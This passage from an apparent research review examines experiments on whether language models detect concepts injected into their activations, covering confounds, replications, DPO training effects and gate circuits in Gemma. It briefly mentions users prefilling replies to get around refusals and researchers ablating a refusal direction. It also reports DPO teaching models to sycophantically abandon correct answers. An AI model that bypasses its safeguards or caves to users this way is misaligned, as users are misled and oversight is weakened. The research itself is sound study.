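The setting is also unnatural, because nobody injects concepts into models during ordinary training or use. A mechanism that detects them must therefore have developed for some other purpose. It might respond to naturally occurring thoughts too, or only to patterns that don't fit the context. If it responds only to those patterns, a model could be good at noticing an injected thought about bread but have no access to a thought about bread that arose from a conversation about sandwiches. The forced-word experiment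 is closer to normal use, because users sometimes prefill replies to get around a model's refusals, and noticing this is useful to an assistant.

Lindsey also used only one or a few prompts for each experiment, and he has no direct evidence of a second-order representation. The model may have detected only that something was unusual, not that it was having a thought about bread.

### Later models

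Lindsey ran these tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's 2026 research on the J-space reports a newer version of the injection test. While Claude was reading a question about injected thoughts, the researchers added the J-space pattern for "lightning". Claude then said the injected thought was about lightning, and the same happened with many other concepts. Because J-space patterns promote particular words, naming the concept correctly is less impressive here than correctly deciding whether anything was injected.

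Other researchers have found detection in open models. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report that *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found it in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) also reproduced it in open models, but its results depended heavily on the prompt. These models could often tell that something had happened without knowing what, and tended to guess common words such as "apple". It is hard to tell from Lindsey's 20% how often Claude did the same, because a trial in which it detected a thought but named the wrong one counted as a failure.

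Replications on the same model can also give different results. Singh and colleagues did not find the effect in Qwen2.5-72B. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found only a weak effect in that model when the prompt had no document, but it scored 79% to 94% when the prompt included any of their documents. A failed replication may therefore be due to the prompt as much as to the model.

In the broadest comparison so far, *LLM Introspection*, Derek Shiller (2026) repeated a year of injection experiments on a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy". He thinks that factors other than introspection can explain much of what looks like introspection in open models. The leading companies' models are the most plausible candidates for real introspection, but outside researchers can't inject concepts into them. Shiller argues that researchers who have that access now have to show that their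 models differ from the open ones.

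## Do simpler explanations account for the detection results?

When Claude says "yes", it notices an injected thought, and that the thought is about bread, both the "yes" and the choice of "bread" need explaining. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey gives more weight to the "yes", because it isn't obvious how a bread vector would make that word more likely. Other researchers have since looked for ways it could, mostly in open models, whose activations anyone can change.

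Several of their proposals are examples of what Morris and Plunkett (2025) call causal bypassing, in which an intervention puts a system into some state and also causes a correct report of that state, but the state itself doesn't cause the report. For example, a drug might make patients anxious and, through a separate effect, make them say yes to everything. A patient who says yes when a doctor asks about anxiety would be right, but would have said yes even without the anxiety. Naming an injected concept is especially open to this problem because injecting the bread vector directly raises the probability of the word "bread". Morris and Plunkett think Lindsey's method excludes bypassing better than other tests of introspection do, but that depends on the injection not directly causing the model to say "yes".

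### A push toward "yes"

One way to look for a shortcut is to inject the same vector and ask a question whose answer is plainly no. If the injection makes "yes" just as much more likely there, the model's answer about injected thoughts tells us nothing about what it noticed. Godet raised this worry about small models in 2025. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, tested it on Llama 3.1 8B by measuring the gap between the model's raw scores for the two answers:

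L = score("YES") − score("NO")

If the model can answer only "yes" or "no", an L of 0 means even odds, and each extra point multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 2.7. When the researchers asked about injected thoughts without injecting any, L was −3.96, which means the probability of "yes" was about 2%. A strong injection in the earliest layer raised L by 3.19 on average for this question and by 3.22 for factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.999.

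Without the factual questions, this result could have looked like a striking success. On a score that corrects for its initial preference for "no", the model detected the strongest early injections 97.3% of the time. But a rise of 3.19 in the log-odds of "yes", from −3.96, still leaves "no" more likely, with "yes" at about 32%. The score mostly measured whether the injection moved the answer toward "yes", and the injection moved every other answer toward "yes" too.

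In the forum post *Introspection or entropy?*, Sridharan (2026) extended the test to 14 open models from five families. On average, an injection moved the detection question only 0.013 points further toward "yes" than it moved questions such as "Is the Earth flat?", well within the noise. But the results varied widely between models. In Qwen 1.7B, the detection question moved 4.14 points further than the factual ones, and in Qwen 32B it moved 2.83 points less.

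Sridharan argues that an injection mainly makes a model less sure of whatever it was going to say. If an injection halves every gap, a question whose gap starts at −8 rises by 4 points, while one that starts at −2 rises by only 1. The detection question will therefore seem more or less sensitive than the factual ones depending on where each started. Across questions, the starting gap predicted most of the shift.

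A reversed version of the test separates lost confidence from a bias toward "yes". A bias toward "yes" should make a model more confident that the Earth is round, while lost confidence should make it less confident. In several models, including Gemma 27B and Qwen 235B, injections pushed such answers toward "no", which is consistent with lost confidence. Sridharan also asked the models whether the current trial was a control trial, and the results were erratic. Qwen 14B became more likely to call an injected trial a control. Mistral 123B became less likely to do so and more confident about the obvious facts, as a model that had detected the injection would. Sridharan suspects that the wording confused some models. That may be right, but it would also weaken any conclusion from the models that fit the pattern.

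### Controls that come closer to the question

Lindsey anticipated that injections might push Claude toward "yes" in general, and found that they did not make it say "yes" to unrelated questions. Sridharan objects that Lindsey counted answers instead of measuring scores. If the score for "yes" rises 4 points from −10, the probability of "yes" goes from 0.005% to 0.25%, which is too small a change to notice in the replies. The same rise from −3 takes the probability from 5% to 73%. An injection could therefore raise the score equally on the detection question and an unrelated one, but change only the answer that was less certain to begin with.

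The objection is sound, but it doesn't fit the largest open models well. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald put 20 unrelated questions to Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, asking each question 750 times with an injection. Among the questions each model would otherwise have answered "no", injections noticeably changed the answers to only one, which was whether it had a special interest in fruits for Qwen (22.7% "yes") and whether snakes have eyelids for Llama (11.2%). They also used the logit lens to follow the odds of "yes" through the layers, which meets Sridharan's objection because the odds can change even when the answer doesn't. Injections mostly lowered the odds for the unrelated questions, but for the detection question they often raised the odds by a factor of 10 to 1,000 in the middle layers, even in trials where the model answered "no". Circuit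 evidence from another open model also counts against the explanation that a single direction pushes the model toward "yes".

Qwen did worse on control questions that resemble the detection question, sometimes wrongly answering yes. In one control, the researchers told Qwen that they would give it the sensation of having hands on half the trials. They then injected an ordinary concept vector and asked whether it had hands it could feel. At one combination of layer and strength, it said yes 29% of the time. When asked in the same format whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, it said yes in 16.3% of coherent replies. Without an injection, it always answered the cow question correctly.

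Detection rates in the same layers were about 30% to 60%, higher than the rate for any of the controls. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model has some real access to its state. But if the 29% measures how readily a disturbed model accepts any odd claim about itself, that readiness could account for half or more of the "yes" answers.

Lederman and Mahowald also showed Qwen a transcript of a researcher questioning another model and asked whether that model had received an injection. Qwen had no evidence either way. When the researchers injected a concept into Qwen itself, it often said that the other model had received one. For injections in many layers, it said this as often as it reported an injection in itself, but for injections in early layers, it did so much less often. Lederman and Mahowald at first took this gap as evidence of direct access. They withdrew the claim after they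 rewrote the long transcript to be about Qwen and found that Qwen's reports of injections in itself became just as rare. The length of the prompt had apparently caused most of the gap. With a short prompt about another model, the gap shrank but often did not disappear.

Hahami and colleagues removed "yes" and "no" from the task. They showed Llama 3.1 8B ten sentences, injected a concept at the tokens of one of them, and asked which sentence had the injected thought. They kept the sentences the same and moved the injection through all ten positions, so neither the wording nor a preference for one number could help Llama answer correctly. Llama chose correctly in up to 88% of trials, compared with 10% for guessing. In another task, two sentences received the same concept at different strengths, and Llama picked the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It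 succeeded only when the injection was in roughly the first ten of its 32 layers.

A push toward "yes" can't explain these results. The model that failed the yes-or-no test evidently had information about the location and size of the disturbance. It is less clear whether the model reported a disturbance. An injection in the first few layers is close to changing the words, and one altered sentence among ten may simply attract more attention. Researchers could test this by keeping the injection and asking which sentence the model likes best. If it still chose the altered one, its answer to the original question would not be specifically about injections.

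### Stopping the injection before the answer

A commenter on Sridharan's post defends the method of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, who stopped the injection before the model answered. Sridharan kept it running during the answer, which adds noise to the scores that determine whether the model says "yes" or "no". The commenter argues that stopping early greatly reduces this noise, and that if the model can then pick the injected concept from a list, the only plausible explanation is introspection on its stored activations.

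Stopping the injection early is an improvement, but it may not remove the bias toward "yes". Hahami and colleagues also confined their injection to a sentence earlier in the prompt, and "yes" still became more likely on the factual questions. The altered activations remain stored after the injection ends, and they affect the processing of later tokens whatever the question is.

The list of concepts is better evidence, because a loss of confidence would not favour the right concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues say that generic noise cannot explain the information the model's choices conveyed about the concept. Lederman and Mahowald accept that traces of the concept persist but doubt that the model recognises them as traces of its own state. A stored bread pattern could make "bread" the most likely choice from a list, just as it makes "bread" a likely next word. They think the experiment doesn't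 clearly separate this effect from recognition.

A similar problem arises in psychology, where someone who has recently seen a word may choose it from a list without remembering having seen it. To test whether a model is doing more than this, researchers could give it the same list, ask it to pick a concept at random, and check whether it picks the injected one just as often.

### Detection without content

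If a model answers "yes" because it has noticed a thought about bread, it should usually be able to say "bread". The largest open models mostly can't name the concept. Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B and had another model grade the replies. Leaving out incoherent replies, Qwen claimed to detect a thought in as many as 53.9% of trials, depending on the layer, but named the concept in no more than 13.9%. Llama's highest rates were 31.7% for detection and 12.9% for naming. Neither model gave a false alarm, although the researchers ran only 30 control trials on Qwen and 50 on Llama.

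Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". This is partly because Qwen gives "apple" a 97% probability when asked to name a word. Llama gives it a probability of only 0.01% for the same request, yet "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Lederman and Mahowald could not explain this. Even excluding "apple", the wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. A model would produce guesses like these if it detected something strange and defaulted to a typical noun.

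Lederman and Mahowald also argue that the wrong guesses were unrelated in meaning to the injected concepts, but their grading partly guarantees this. They told the grader to accept related words, such as "cold" for "snow", so any guess marked wrong was unrelated almost by definition. The low rate of correct answers is stronger evidence, since such lenient grading would have raised it.

Their other experiments show that detection and naming can change separately. In Lindsey's prompt, the model first acknowledges the instructions with "Ok". Lederman and Mahowald replaced "Ok" with the concept they were about to inject, so that the model appeared to have said "Bread", for example, for no reason. Qwen's rate of correct naming rose from 6.1% to 23.8% at the layer where this hint helped most, but its detection rate never rose by more than 11.4 points. The word caused no false alarms when nothing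 was injected. Qwen seems to have used it to work out what it had detected.

The timing of Qwen's guesses supports the same conclusion. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into its replies. Correct ones came later, at about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and 43 words for layer 35. The vector was still acting on the model as it wrote, so a later guess gave the vector more time to steer the text away from "apple" and toward the right word. When the injection stopped at the end of the prompt, detection hardly changed, but for injections in later layers Qwen mentioned the concept much less often.

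This fits what Sridharan calls concept leakage, in which the vector supplies the concept's name after the model has said "yes". Sridharan tested it by injecting one concept, such as masquerades, while asking whether the model detected a thought about another, such as oceans. None of the 14 models was significantly more likely to say yes when the injected concept matched the one in the question.

Leakage during the reply can't explain all of the results. For injections in layers 20 to 40, stopping the injection early made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept. In the trials where it stopped early, no vector was acting on Qwen's words, so any information about the concept must have come from the stored activations. Correct naming was uncommon for injections in these layers, so the access was weak.

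Lederman and Mahowald think the models have a genuine mechanism for noticing that something is unusual but then confabulate what it is, which they compare to Nisbett and Wilson's account of confabulation in people. They do not regard these results as a case against introspection. The results do limit what a model's report can be used for. When a model says "I detect an injected thought about apples", it may be reliable about the presence of an injected thought but not about its subject.

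### A failed replication on the same model

An independent researcher ran Lindsey's test on Llama 3.1 405B and had no success in 400 trials with an injection, and no false alarms in 80 trials without one. The injected concepts were "love" and text in capital letters, both of which had worked on Claude. Weak injections left no trace of the concept in the replies, strong ones made the model write strings of "caps caps caps", and no strength in between produced a coherent report that named the concept.

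Lederman and Mahowald got positive results from the same model, and the choice of layer probably explains much of the difference. The failed replication ran 400 trials at layer 84 of 126, to match the depth at which Claude had done best, and further trials at layers 70 to 100. Lederman and Mahowald found that Llama did best with injections at layer 30. At layer 80, it named the concept in only 0.7% of coherent replies, even under their generous grading. That rate would give about three successes in 400 trials. The failed replication also used compressed weights and only two concepts. Its result shows that Claude's best settings don't carry over to Llama, but it is weak evidence that Llama can't detect injections.

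### Tampering or general strangeness

The models may instead be detecting that a conversation is strange. Every trial in Lindsey's experiment was either normal or injected, so "someone altered my activations" and "something odd is going on" were true in exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues added what they call gaslight trials, in which only the second was true. They left the activations alone and, in text placed before the question, told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, could not stop thinking about it, and had to relate everything it said to that concept.

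At first, the models could only report an injection or report none. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of detections, but they also reported injections in gaslight trials. Gemma 3 27B was the most extreme case. It gave no false alarms in normal trials and reported 10.9% of real injections, but it reported an injection in 48.5% of gaslight trials.

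A model might answer this way because it had no better option, since the text really was an attempt to introduce a thought. Singh and colleagues therefore let the models choose between no intervention, an injection and a manipulated prompt. Llama 70B performed near chance and chose "injection" too often. Qwen3-32B mostly said nothing had happened. With a second wording of the prompt, Llama gave the following answers.

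| What the researchers did | Llama said "nothing" | Llama said "injection" | Llama said "manipulated prompt" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Singh and colleagues count this as another failure because, when there was a real injection, Llama named each of the two kinds of intervention almost equally often. But Llama said "injection" more than twice as often after an injection as after a manipulated prompt. If each kind of trial were equally common, about 58% of its "injection" answers would be correct, compared with 33% for random answers. The rates varied a lot between concepts, so this is only a hint, but Llama's answers with this wording did not depend on strangeness alone.

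The choice of layer may also have made the task harder. For each model, Singh and colleagues used the layer and strength at which it detected injections most accurately, and for Llama 70B that was layer 2 of 80. Adding a vector that early has much the same effect as changing the words of the prompt, so it is harder to distinguish from a manipulated prompt than an injection two thirds of the way through the network, where Claude did best.

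How much the gaslight trials count against introspection depends on what the models should have noticed. A prompt that makes a model think about sushi changes its activations, just as tampering with them does. A model with perfect access to its thoughts might detect sushi in both cases without knowing where it came from. People likewise can have a tune stuck in their head and be unable to say where they heard it. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor could represent what a state contains without representing its origin. Their experiment therefore undermines the claim that these models detect tampering with their activations as such, but it does less to undermine the weaker claim that they notice when their own state is unusual.

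They conclude only that success in the original test isn't evidence of introspective abilities, and don't claim that the models lack them. They expect that researchers could train a model to tell the two interventions apart, but they say this still wouldn't show that the model represents its own states. It might only have learned to recognize the patterns an injection produces.

### Labels that the input gives away

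In another group of experiments, researchers ask models to report activations that nobody has altered. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted neurofeedback. In the human version, a person looks at pictures of spiders while a scanner turns their brain activity into a fear score, and they learn to lower the score by watching it change.

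In the version for models, the researchers ran sentences about everyday moral behaviour through Llama and Qwen models and gave each sentence a label based on the activations it produced:

label = 1 if w · h > c, otherwise 0

Here h is the average of the activations over the sentence, w is a direction the researchers chose, and c is a cut-off. Ji-An and colleagues showed the model a series of labelled sentences, without explaining what the labels meant, then asked it to label a new sentence. They reasoned that the model could answer correctly only by monitoring the activations that determined the label.

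Accuracy improved with more examples and was highest when w was the direction that best separated moral from immoral sentences. Other directions came from principal component analysis, and accuracy was higher for those along which activations varied more. The models fell well short of an ideal observer. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor a small part of their internal activity, and call this part a "metacognitive space".

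But a model could also get the labels right by reading the sentences. One says "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", and another replaces "loved" with "hated". If the first is labelled 0 and the second 1, a model may learn to associate 1 with bad behaviour, as it would in ordinary learning from examples.

Singh and colleagues tested this by shuffling the moral labels before calculating the direction w. The result was still a definite direction in the model's activations, and a model able to read its activations could in principle report it, but it no longer corresponded to anything in the meaning of the sentences. Llama's accuracy fell almost to the accuracy of always giving the more common label.

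For the principal components, a simple classifier predicted the labels at least as well as Llama did, using only the average of the vectors for a sentence's words before the network had processed them. An outsider who saw only the words would therefore have done no worse than the model, so these results provide no evidence of privileged access.

The shuffled labels are a harsh test, because people can't report the activity of an arbitrary set of their neurons either. Ji-An and colleagues claim only that models can monitor some directions. A model might have access to its own representation of how morally wrong a sentence is and not to a random mixture of activations. But for the directions on which models do well, an outsider could infer the answer from the sentence's words. Singh and colleagues say that a better version of the task might still demonstrate privileged access. It could use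 sentences that a model represents as morally worse than an outsider would expect from their wording.

Ji-An and colleagues also asked models to write new sentences that would produce a given label, and the models often could. The same objection applies, since a model that has inferred that 1 means bad behaviour only has to write about bad behaviour.

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had models rate the strength of competing beliefs and tried to rule out such explanations. They kept the text the same but injected an activation representing the false answer, such as Rome as the capital of France. The models then rated the false belief as stronger and the true one as weaker. A model relying only on the text would have given the same ratings as before.

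Singh and colleagues reply that the model may be estimating belief strength from the names, for instance from how common "Rome" is. The injection would then change how the model processes the names, and so change its estimate, without the model using the beliefs. Given only the names, their classifier had done as well as the models. The injection does show that the ratings depend on an internal state, but not that this state is the strength of a belief.

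### Trained denials

In his December 2026 review of the injection experiments, Shiller discusses complicating factors, including that models deny having mental states because of what they have learned about being an AI. He examines how these denials relate to the models' accurate answers. A denial can hide a detection, since a model that has learned to say it has no thoughts may say so whatever its activations contain.

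Training a model to deny having thoughts could also create the appearance of detection. Suppose a model answers "no" to almost any question about having a thought. It will give almost no false alarms, which will look like good judgement. If an injection disturbs the model enough to weaken this habit, the model will sometimes answer "yes", but almost only in injected trials. The experiment would then record some detections and almost no false alarms, even though the model had not monitored its internal states. This would be the loss of confidence Sridharan describes, and the training would explain why the model was confident in the first place.

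Zero false alarms are therefore less impressive than they seem, and the best control questions are those that a model has learned to deny as firmly as it denies detecting an injection. The question about hands comes close, because assistants also learn to deny having bodies. Qwen answered yes to it 29% of the time after an injection, which suggests that injections make Qwen less likely to deny such things. Its higher rate on the detection question suggests that this effect doesn't fully explain its detection reports. The comparison would be more convincing if the researchers had chosen two questions that Qwen denied equally strongly without an injection.

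Shiller concludes that such factors generally undermine the case for introspection in language models, though he doesn't consider the question settled. He doesn't assume that current training is likely to produce introspection. Someone who did could read the same mixed results as signs of a real but unreliable ability. Shiller's caution seems right for injected thoughts, since models have no occasion to report them during pretraining.

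Only Anthropic can run these controls on the Claude models that gave the original results. It could measure Claude's scores for "yes" and "no" on questions that Claude answers "no" to equally firmly, and could stop the injection before Claude replies. It could also add gaslight trials, with the injection two thirds of the way through the network instead of near the input. If Claude reported the real injections, attributed the effects of the obsessive prompts to those prompts and still denied having hands, neither lost confidence nor general strangeness would explain its answers very well. Claude might still have learned only what an injection looks like from the inside, and researchers would have to trace the circuit that produces the "yes" to find out.

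## Which stage of training makes detection possible?

Researchers need a model's activations to find the circuit behind a "yes", and they also need copies of the model from earlier in its training to find out when that circuit developed. Some developers of open models make both available. Macar, Yang and colleagues used such models in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* to study how models detect injected concepts and when in training this ability appears.

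### The same question at each stage

Most of their experiments used Google's Gemma 3 27B. They injected 500 concepts about three fifths of the way through the network, asked Lindsey's question, and had another model judge 100 replies per concept. The finished assistant detected an injected thought in 38.2% of these trials and never reported one when there was none. It detected garlic every time and bread 91% of the time, but never silk, mirrors or irony.

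The base model said "yes" just as readily, but its answers did not distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one. It claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection and in 39.5% to 41.7% of trials with one, depending on the strength. The model is told in its prompt that half the trials contain an injection, so a base model that was only predicting a believable next line for the AI in the transcript might well write "yes" about that often.

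The base model's false alarms probably don't come from its prompt format, although the researchers prompted it with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels instead of the usual chat format. The finished Gemma gave no false alarms with plain labels either, though it detected fewer injections than with the chat format. But it gave false alarms when the researchers rewrote the exchange as a story, or as a conversation between a researcher called Alice and an AI called Bob. The ability therefore works best when the model answers as the Assistant.

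Macar and colleagues tested which stage of post-training makes detection possible using OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage. Discrimination, the detection rate minus the false positive rate, was −11.5 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning and +9.8 after DPO, with almost no false positives. Reinforcement learning came after DPO, so it can't have been necessary for this improvement.

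A negative score means the model said "yes" more often without an injection than with one. The scoring may partly explain this, because the judge counted incoherent replies as failures to detect, and injections can make replies incoherent. The positive score is modest. After DPO, the model both detected and correctly named the concept in only 3.5% of injected trials.

### Learning from a difference

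For both the preferred and the rejected reply in a pair, DPO compares the log probability the model now gives with the one it gave before this training:

gain(reply) = log P(reply now) − log P(reply at the start)

The loss depends on the difference between the two gains:

loss = −log σ(β · [gain(preferred) − gain(rejected)])

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference between the two gains affects the loss. At the start of training both gains are zero, so the loss is −log 0.5, about 0.693. If training raises the log probability of the preferred reply by 4 and lowers the log probability of the rejected reply by 6, the difference is 10. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.313.

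Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred reply would make everything in it more likely, including a polite opening that both replies share. In DPO, the shared opening contributes about equally to both gains, so it hardly affects the loss, and the model learns mainly from the differences between the replies.

Macar and colleagues tested whether this contrast matters by training OLMo's supervised-stage model in several ways, each time with the same 5,000 randomly chosen pairs. They trained only a small set of added weights. The last column gives the share of injected trials in which the model detected the concept and named it correctly.

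| Training | Discrimination (points) | Detected and named |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard DPO | +14.4 | 7.0% |
| DPO without the comparison to the starting model | +12.8 | 5.8% |
| DPO with the labels shuffled | +0.6 | 3.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on preferred replies | −13.5 | 4.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on rejected replies | −16.2 | 4.6% |
| DPO with the labels reversed | −21.8 | 1.0% |

The preferred replies were the same in the first and fourth rows, so their text can't explain the difference between +14.4 and −13.5. Training with a different formula that also rewarded a gap between the two replies scored +14.3. Supervised fine-tuning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model did not help, which suggests that DPO doesn't work merely by limiting how much the model changes. The shuffled run shows that the model also needs a consistent preference. Supervised fine-tuning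 wasn't a necessary first step, since DPO applied directly to the base model scored +8.4.

The contrast is weaker in the last column. Supervised fine-tuning on preferred replies produced correct names in 4.6% of injected trials, compared with 3.5% for the developers' own DPO model. The models that scored badly overall could still occasionally name a concept, but they also claimed to detect one when none had been injected. Much of DPO's advantage therefore comes from fewer false alarms.

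DPO does not reliably produce detection. In OLMo, discrimination vanished when β was 0.5 instead of 0.1. When Macar and colleagues applied DPO to Gemma's base model, the best result was +4.6, compared with +38.2 for Google's finished assistant. Other stages or data in Google's post-training presumably mattered. The stage-by-stage evidence comes from one family of models, so a different training process might produce the ability at a different stage.

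### Data chosen for other purposes

The developers of OLMo did not choose the data for either stage to teach introspection. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists categories including chat, mathematics, coding, science and safety. The failure of supervised fine-tuning therefore shows that imitating ordinary assistant replies was not enough, but it leaves open what would happen if a model imitated many introspective reports at this stage.

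It is also unclear what in the preference data produced detection. When Macar and colleagues removed any one of eight kinds of data, discrimination stayed between +8.3 and +14.2. Training on a single kind gave scores from +3.8 for safety data, close to the margin of error, to +14.9 for multilingual data. The score was still +11.5 without safety data, which one might expect to matter most because it contains many refusals and could teach a model to say "no".

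How developers made the pairs may explain why the subject matters so little. In many pairs, one large model wrote the preferred reply and a much smaller one wrote the rejected reply, so the two may differ slightly in the same ways whether the prompt is about algebra or Swahili. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that such differences can pass on a trait that no single example displays.

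Blank and colleagues measured how often the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. The rate rose from 12% after supervised fine-tuning to 32% after DPO, although they found no example of this behaviour in the preference data. Qwen3-32B gave in 22.5 times as often as the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. When the researchers trained only on preference pairs made from these two models' replies, the rate was 35%. When they reversed the labels, it fell to 0.6%. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did.

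Detection shows a similar pattern. DPO has an effect, supervised fine-tuning has little, and reversing the labels has the opposite effect. Perhaps the larger model is less inclined to accept an odd claim about itself, and DPO passes on this caution. Researchers could test this by measuring the false alarm rates of various pairs of models and checking whether they predict the false alarm rate of a model trained on each pair's replies.

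The advantage of contrast isn't specific to introspection either. OLMo's developers found that further supervised training on Qwen3-32B's written reasoning made their reasoning model worse, but DPO that paired the same reasoning with weaker attempts improved it. They concluded that the model had little left to learn from imitation. Detection may have improved for a similarly general reason.

### How a disturbance switches off the "no"

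Macar and colleagues then looked for the circuit in the finished Gemma. Besides attention, each layer has a part called an MLP, which processes each position separately. The MLP in layer 45 of 62 mattered most. When they replaced its output with its average output from trials without an injection, detection fell from 39.0% to 24.2%. They found no single attention head that made a clear difference.

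They then used a separately trained dictionary to split the MLP outputs into features, and looked for the features that pushed the answer most strongly towards "no". They called the top 200 "gate features". In ordinary text, the strongest gate feature responds just before emphatic negatives such as "can't say no" and "a resounding NO". During the detection question, it is most active when there is no injection, and it weakens as the injection gets stronger. It also weakens if the researchers reverse the sign of the injected vector.

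Hundreds of thousands of other features, mostly in earlier layers, carry the disturbance to the gates. Macar and colleagues call them evidence carriers. Each carrier responds more strongly as the injection moves the activations in a direction that carrier is sensitive to. One carrier for granite responds to geological terms, and one for constellations responds to astronomy. Others respond to several concepts and seem to relate to interjections or changes of tone. Each carrier has little effect alone, but together they suppress the gates.

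If someone injects "bread", the sequence is roughly as follows:

1. The vector activates features related to food, along with some that respond to many different concepts.
2. These activate carriers in the layers just after the injection.
3. The carriers suppress the gates, mostly in layer 45 and later.
4. With less pushing the answer towards "no", the model becomes more likely to say "yes".

To test these steps, the researchers left the injection in place but reset the gate features to the values they would have had without it. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gate values from injected trials into trials without an injection, the model reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. So the gates are partly responsible for the answer even without the rest of the disturbance.

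Resetting the carriers to the values they have without an injection roughly doubled the strongest gate's activity. But reducing detection from 38.6% to 13.8% required resetting about 441,000 carriers, and a change that large removes much of what the network represents about the injected concept.

The features that most strongly promoted "yes" had no measurable effect on detection. The model seems to answer "yes" mainly because its tendency to answer "no" is weaker. Naming the concept depends largely on something other than the gates. When the researchers started the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, resetting the gates reduced correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

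This circuit is more complicated than a single direction in the activations that pushes Gemma towards "yes". For 23.3% of the pairs of easily detected concepts, Gemma reported an injection whether researchers added the difference between the two concepts (say, garlic minus trees) or its reverse. If a single direction were responsible, these would have had opposite effects. The strength of the vector also didn't explain which concepts Gemma detected, so Gemma isn't simply reacting to the overall size of its activations.

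Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, found a similar division of labour by another method. They object that a separately trained dictionary may not match the model's own computation, and that a model used to judge free-form replies may be unreliable. So they injected a concept at one of ten marked positions and, before the model wrote anything, compared its scores for the ten positions and "none". Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B all chose the right position more often than chance, but they did worse than chance when the injected vectors were random ones of the same size.

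Zou and colleagues found a group of attention heads that affects whether the model reports any position, and one or two heads in a later layer that help choose which position. When they reset the first group to the values it has without an injection, the model tended to answer "none", even if the later heads still carried the location. This supports the idea of a gate, but the heads are a different part of the network from the MLP features in the larger Gemma. Macar and colleagues mostly tested heads one at a time, so they could have missed a group that works together. Neither study fully explains how the disturbance reaches the answer.

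### Was the circuit there before post-training?

Gemma's strongest gate responded much less clearly to injections in the base model than after post-training, when its activity fell sharply as the injection grew stronger. Macar and colleagues take this as evidence that post-training developed the mechanism rather than bringing out one that already existed. Replacing the output of individual layers in the base model had no clear effect on detection.

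Both results are weaker than they sound. The researchers used the finished assistant's dictionary for the base model too, so that they could compare the same features. If the base model arranged a similar mechanism differently, this dictionary might not show it. The test on individual layers avoids this problem, but it could reveal little because the base model's answers didn't depend on the injection to begin with.

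In a workshop abstract, Macar and colleagues described detection more cautiously as "largely elicited by post-training". A reader of their forum summary suggested that preference training might connect existing representations to a report. In the reader's research on refusals, base models already represented sensitive content, and post-training connected that representation to a refusal. Ferrando's experiments on unfamiliar names also point to this kind of connection, since the chat model declined questions based on a signal from the base model.

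To test this, researchers could train a new dictionary on the base model and check whether injections activate features similar to the carriers. If they do, and only the link to "no" is missing, post-training added that link. Researchers could also freeze the layers that contain the carriers, apply DPO only to the later layers, and see whether detection still appears.

### What the tendency to refuse hides

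Post-training may also hide some of the ability it makes possible. Assistants learn to refuse harmful requests, and they often learn to deny having thoughts. Macar and colleagues found a direction for refusal in Gemma by comparing its activations on harmful and harmless requests, then weakened that direction throughout the network. At a lower injection strength than in the main experiments, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the model detected and named the concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%. False positives also rose, from zero to 7.3%.

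The gates still worked in the altered model, so the default "no" is not simply a refusal. Weakening refusal also improved discrimination in four other models, though by very different amounts. A random direction of the same size did not help.

The increase in detection may reflect only a lower standard for saying "yes", rather than better monitoring. Suppose each trial produces an internal score, the scores follow a bell curve, and an injection raises them all by the same amount. The model says "yes" when the score passes a threshold. The altered Gemma's detection rate of 63.8% and false positive rate of 7.3% would then mean that an injection raises the score by about 1.8 standard deviations. If the unaltered model had the same scores but a threshold high enough to cut detection to 10.8%, its false positive rate would be about 0.1%, which most experiments would record as zero.

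On this simple picture, refusal training left the signal intact but made the model less likely to report it. This fits Macar and colleagues' view that the model's ability is greater than its usual answers suggest. If so, the rise from 10.8% to 63.8% could have happened without any improvement in the signal.

A further experiment targeted the denials directly, using DPO on about 1,000 pairs in which the preferred reply affirmed having internal states and the rejected one denied it. In most of the five models tested, detection improved and false positives stayed near zero. Pairs that taught only an emotional style greatly increased false positives, and pairs that taught tentative wording had no effect. Changing the content of the denials therefore mattered, beyond making the models sound more human.

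Supervised fine-tuning on the same data did not have this effect, and often made models claim to detect thoughts whether or not any were present. This is the closest these experiments come to testing the effect of imitating introspective text. But the examples were general statements about having feelings or similar states. None depended on the model's activations at the time, so the model could learn to reproduce them without detecting anything about those activations.

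### One vector added to the network

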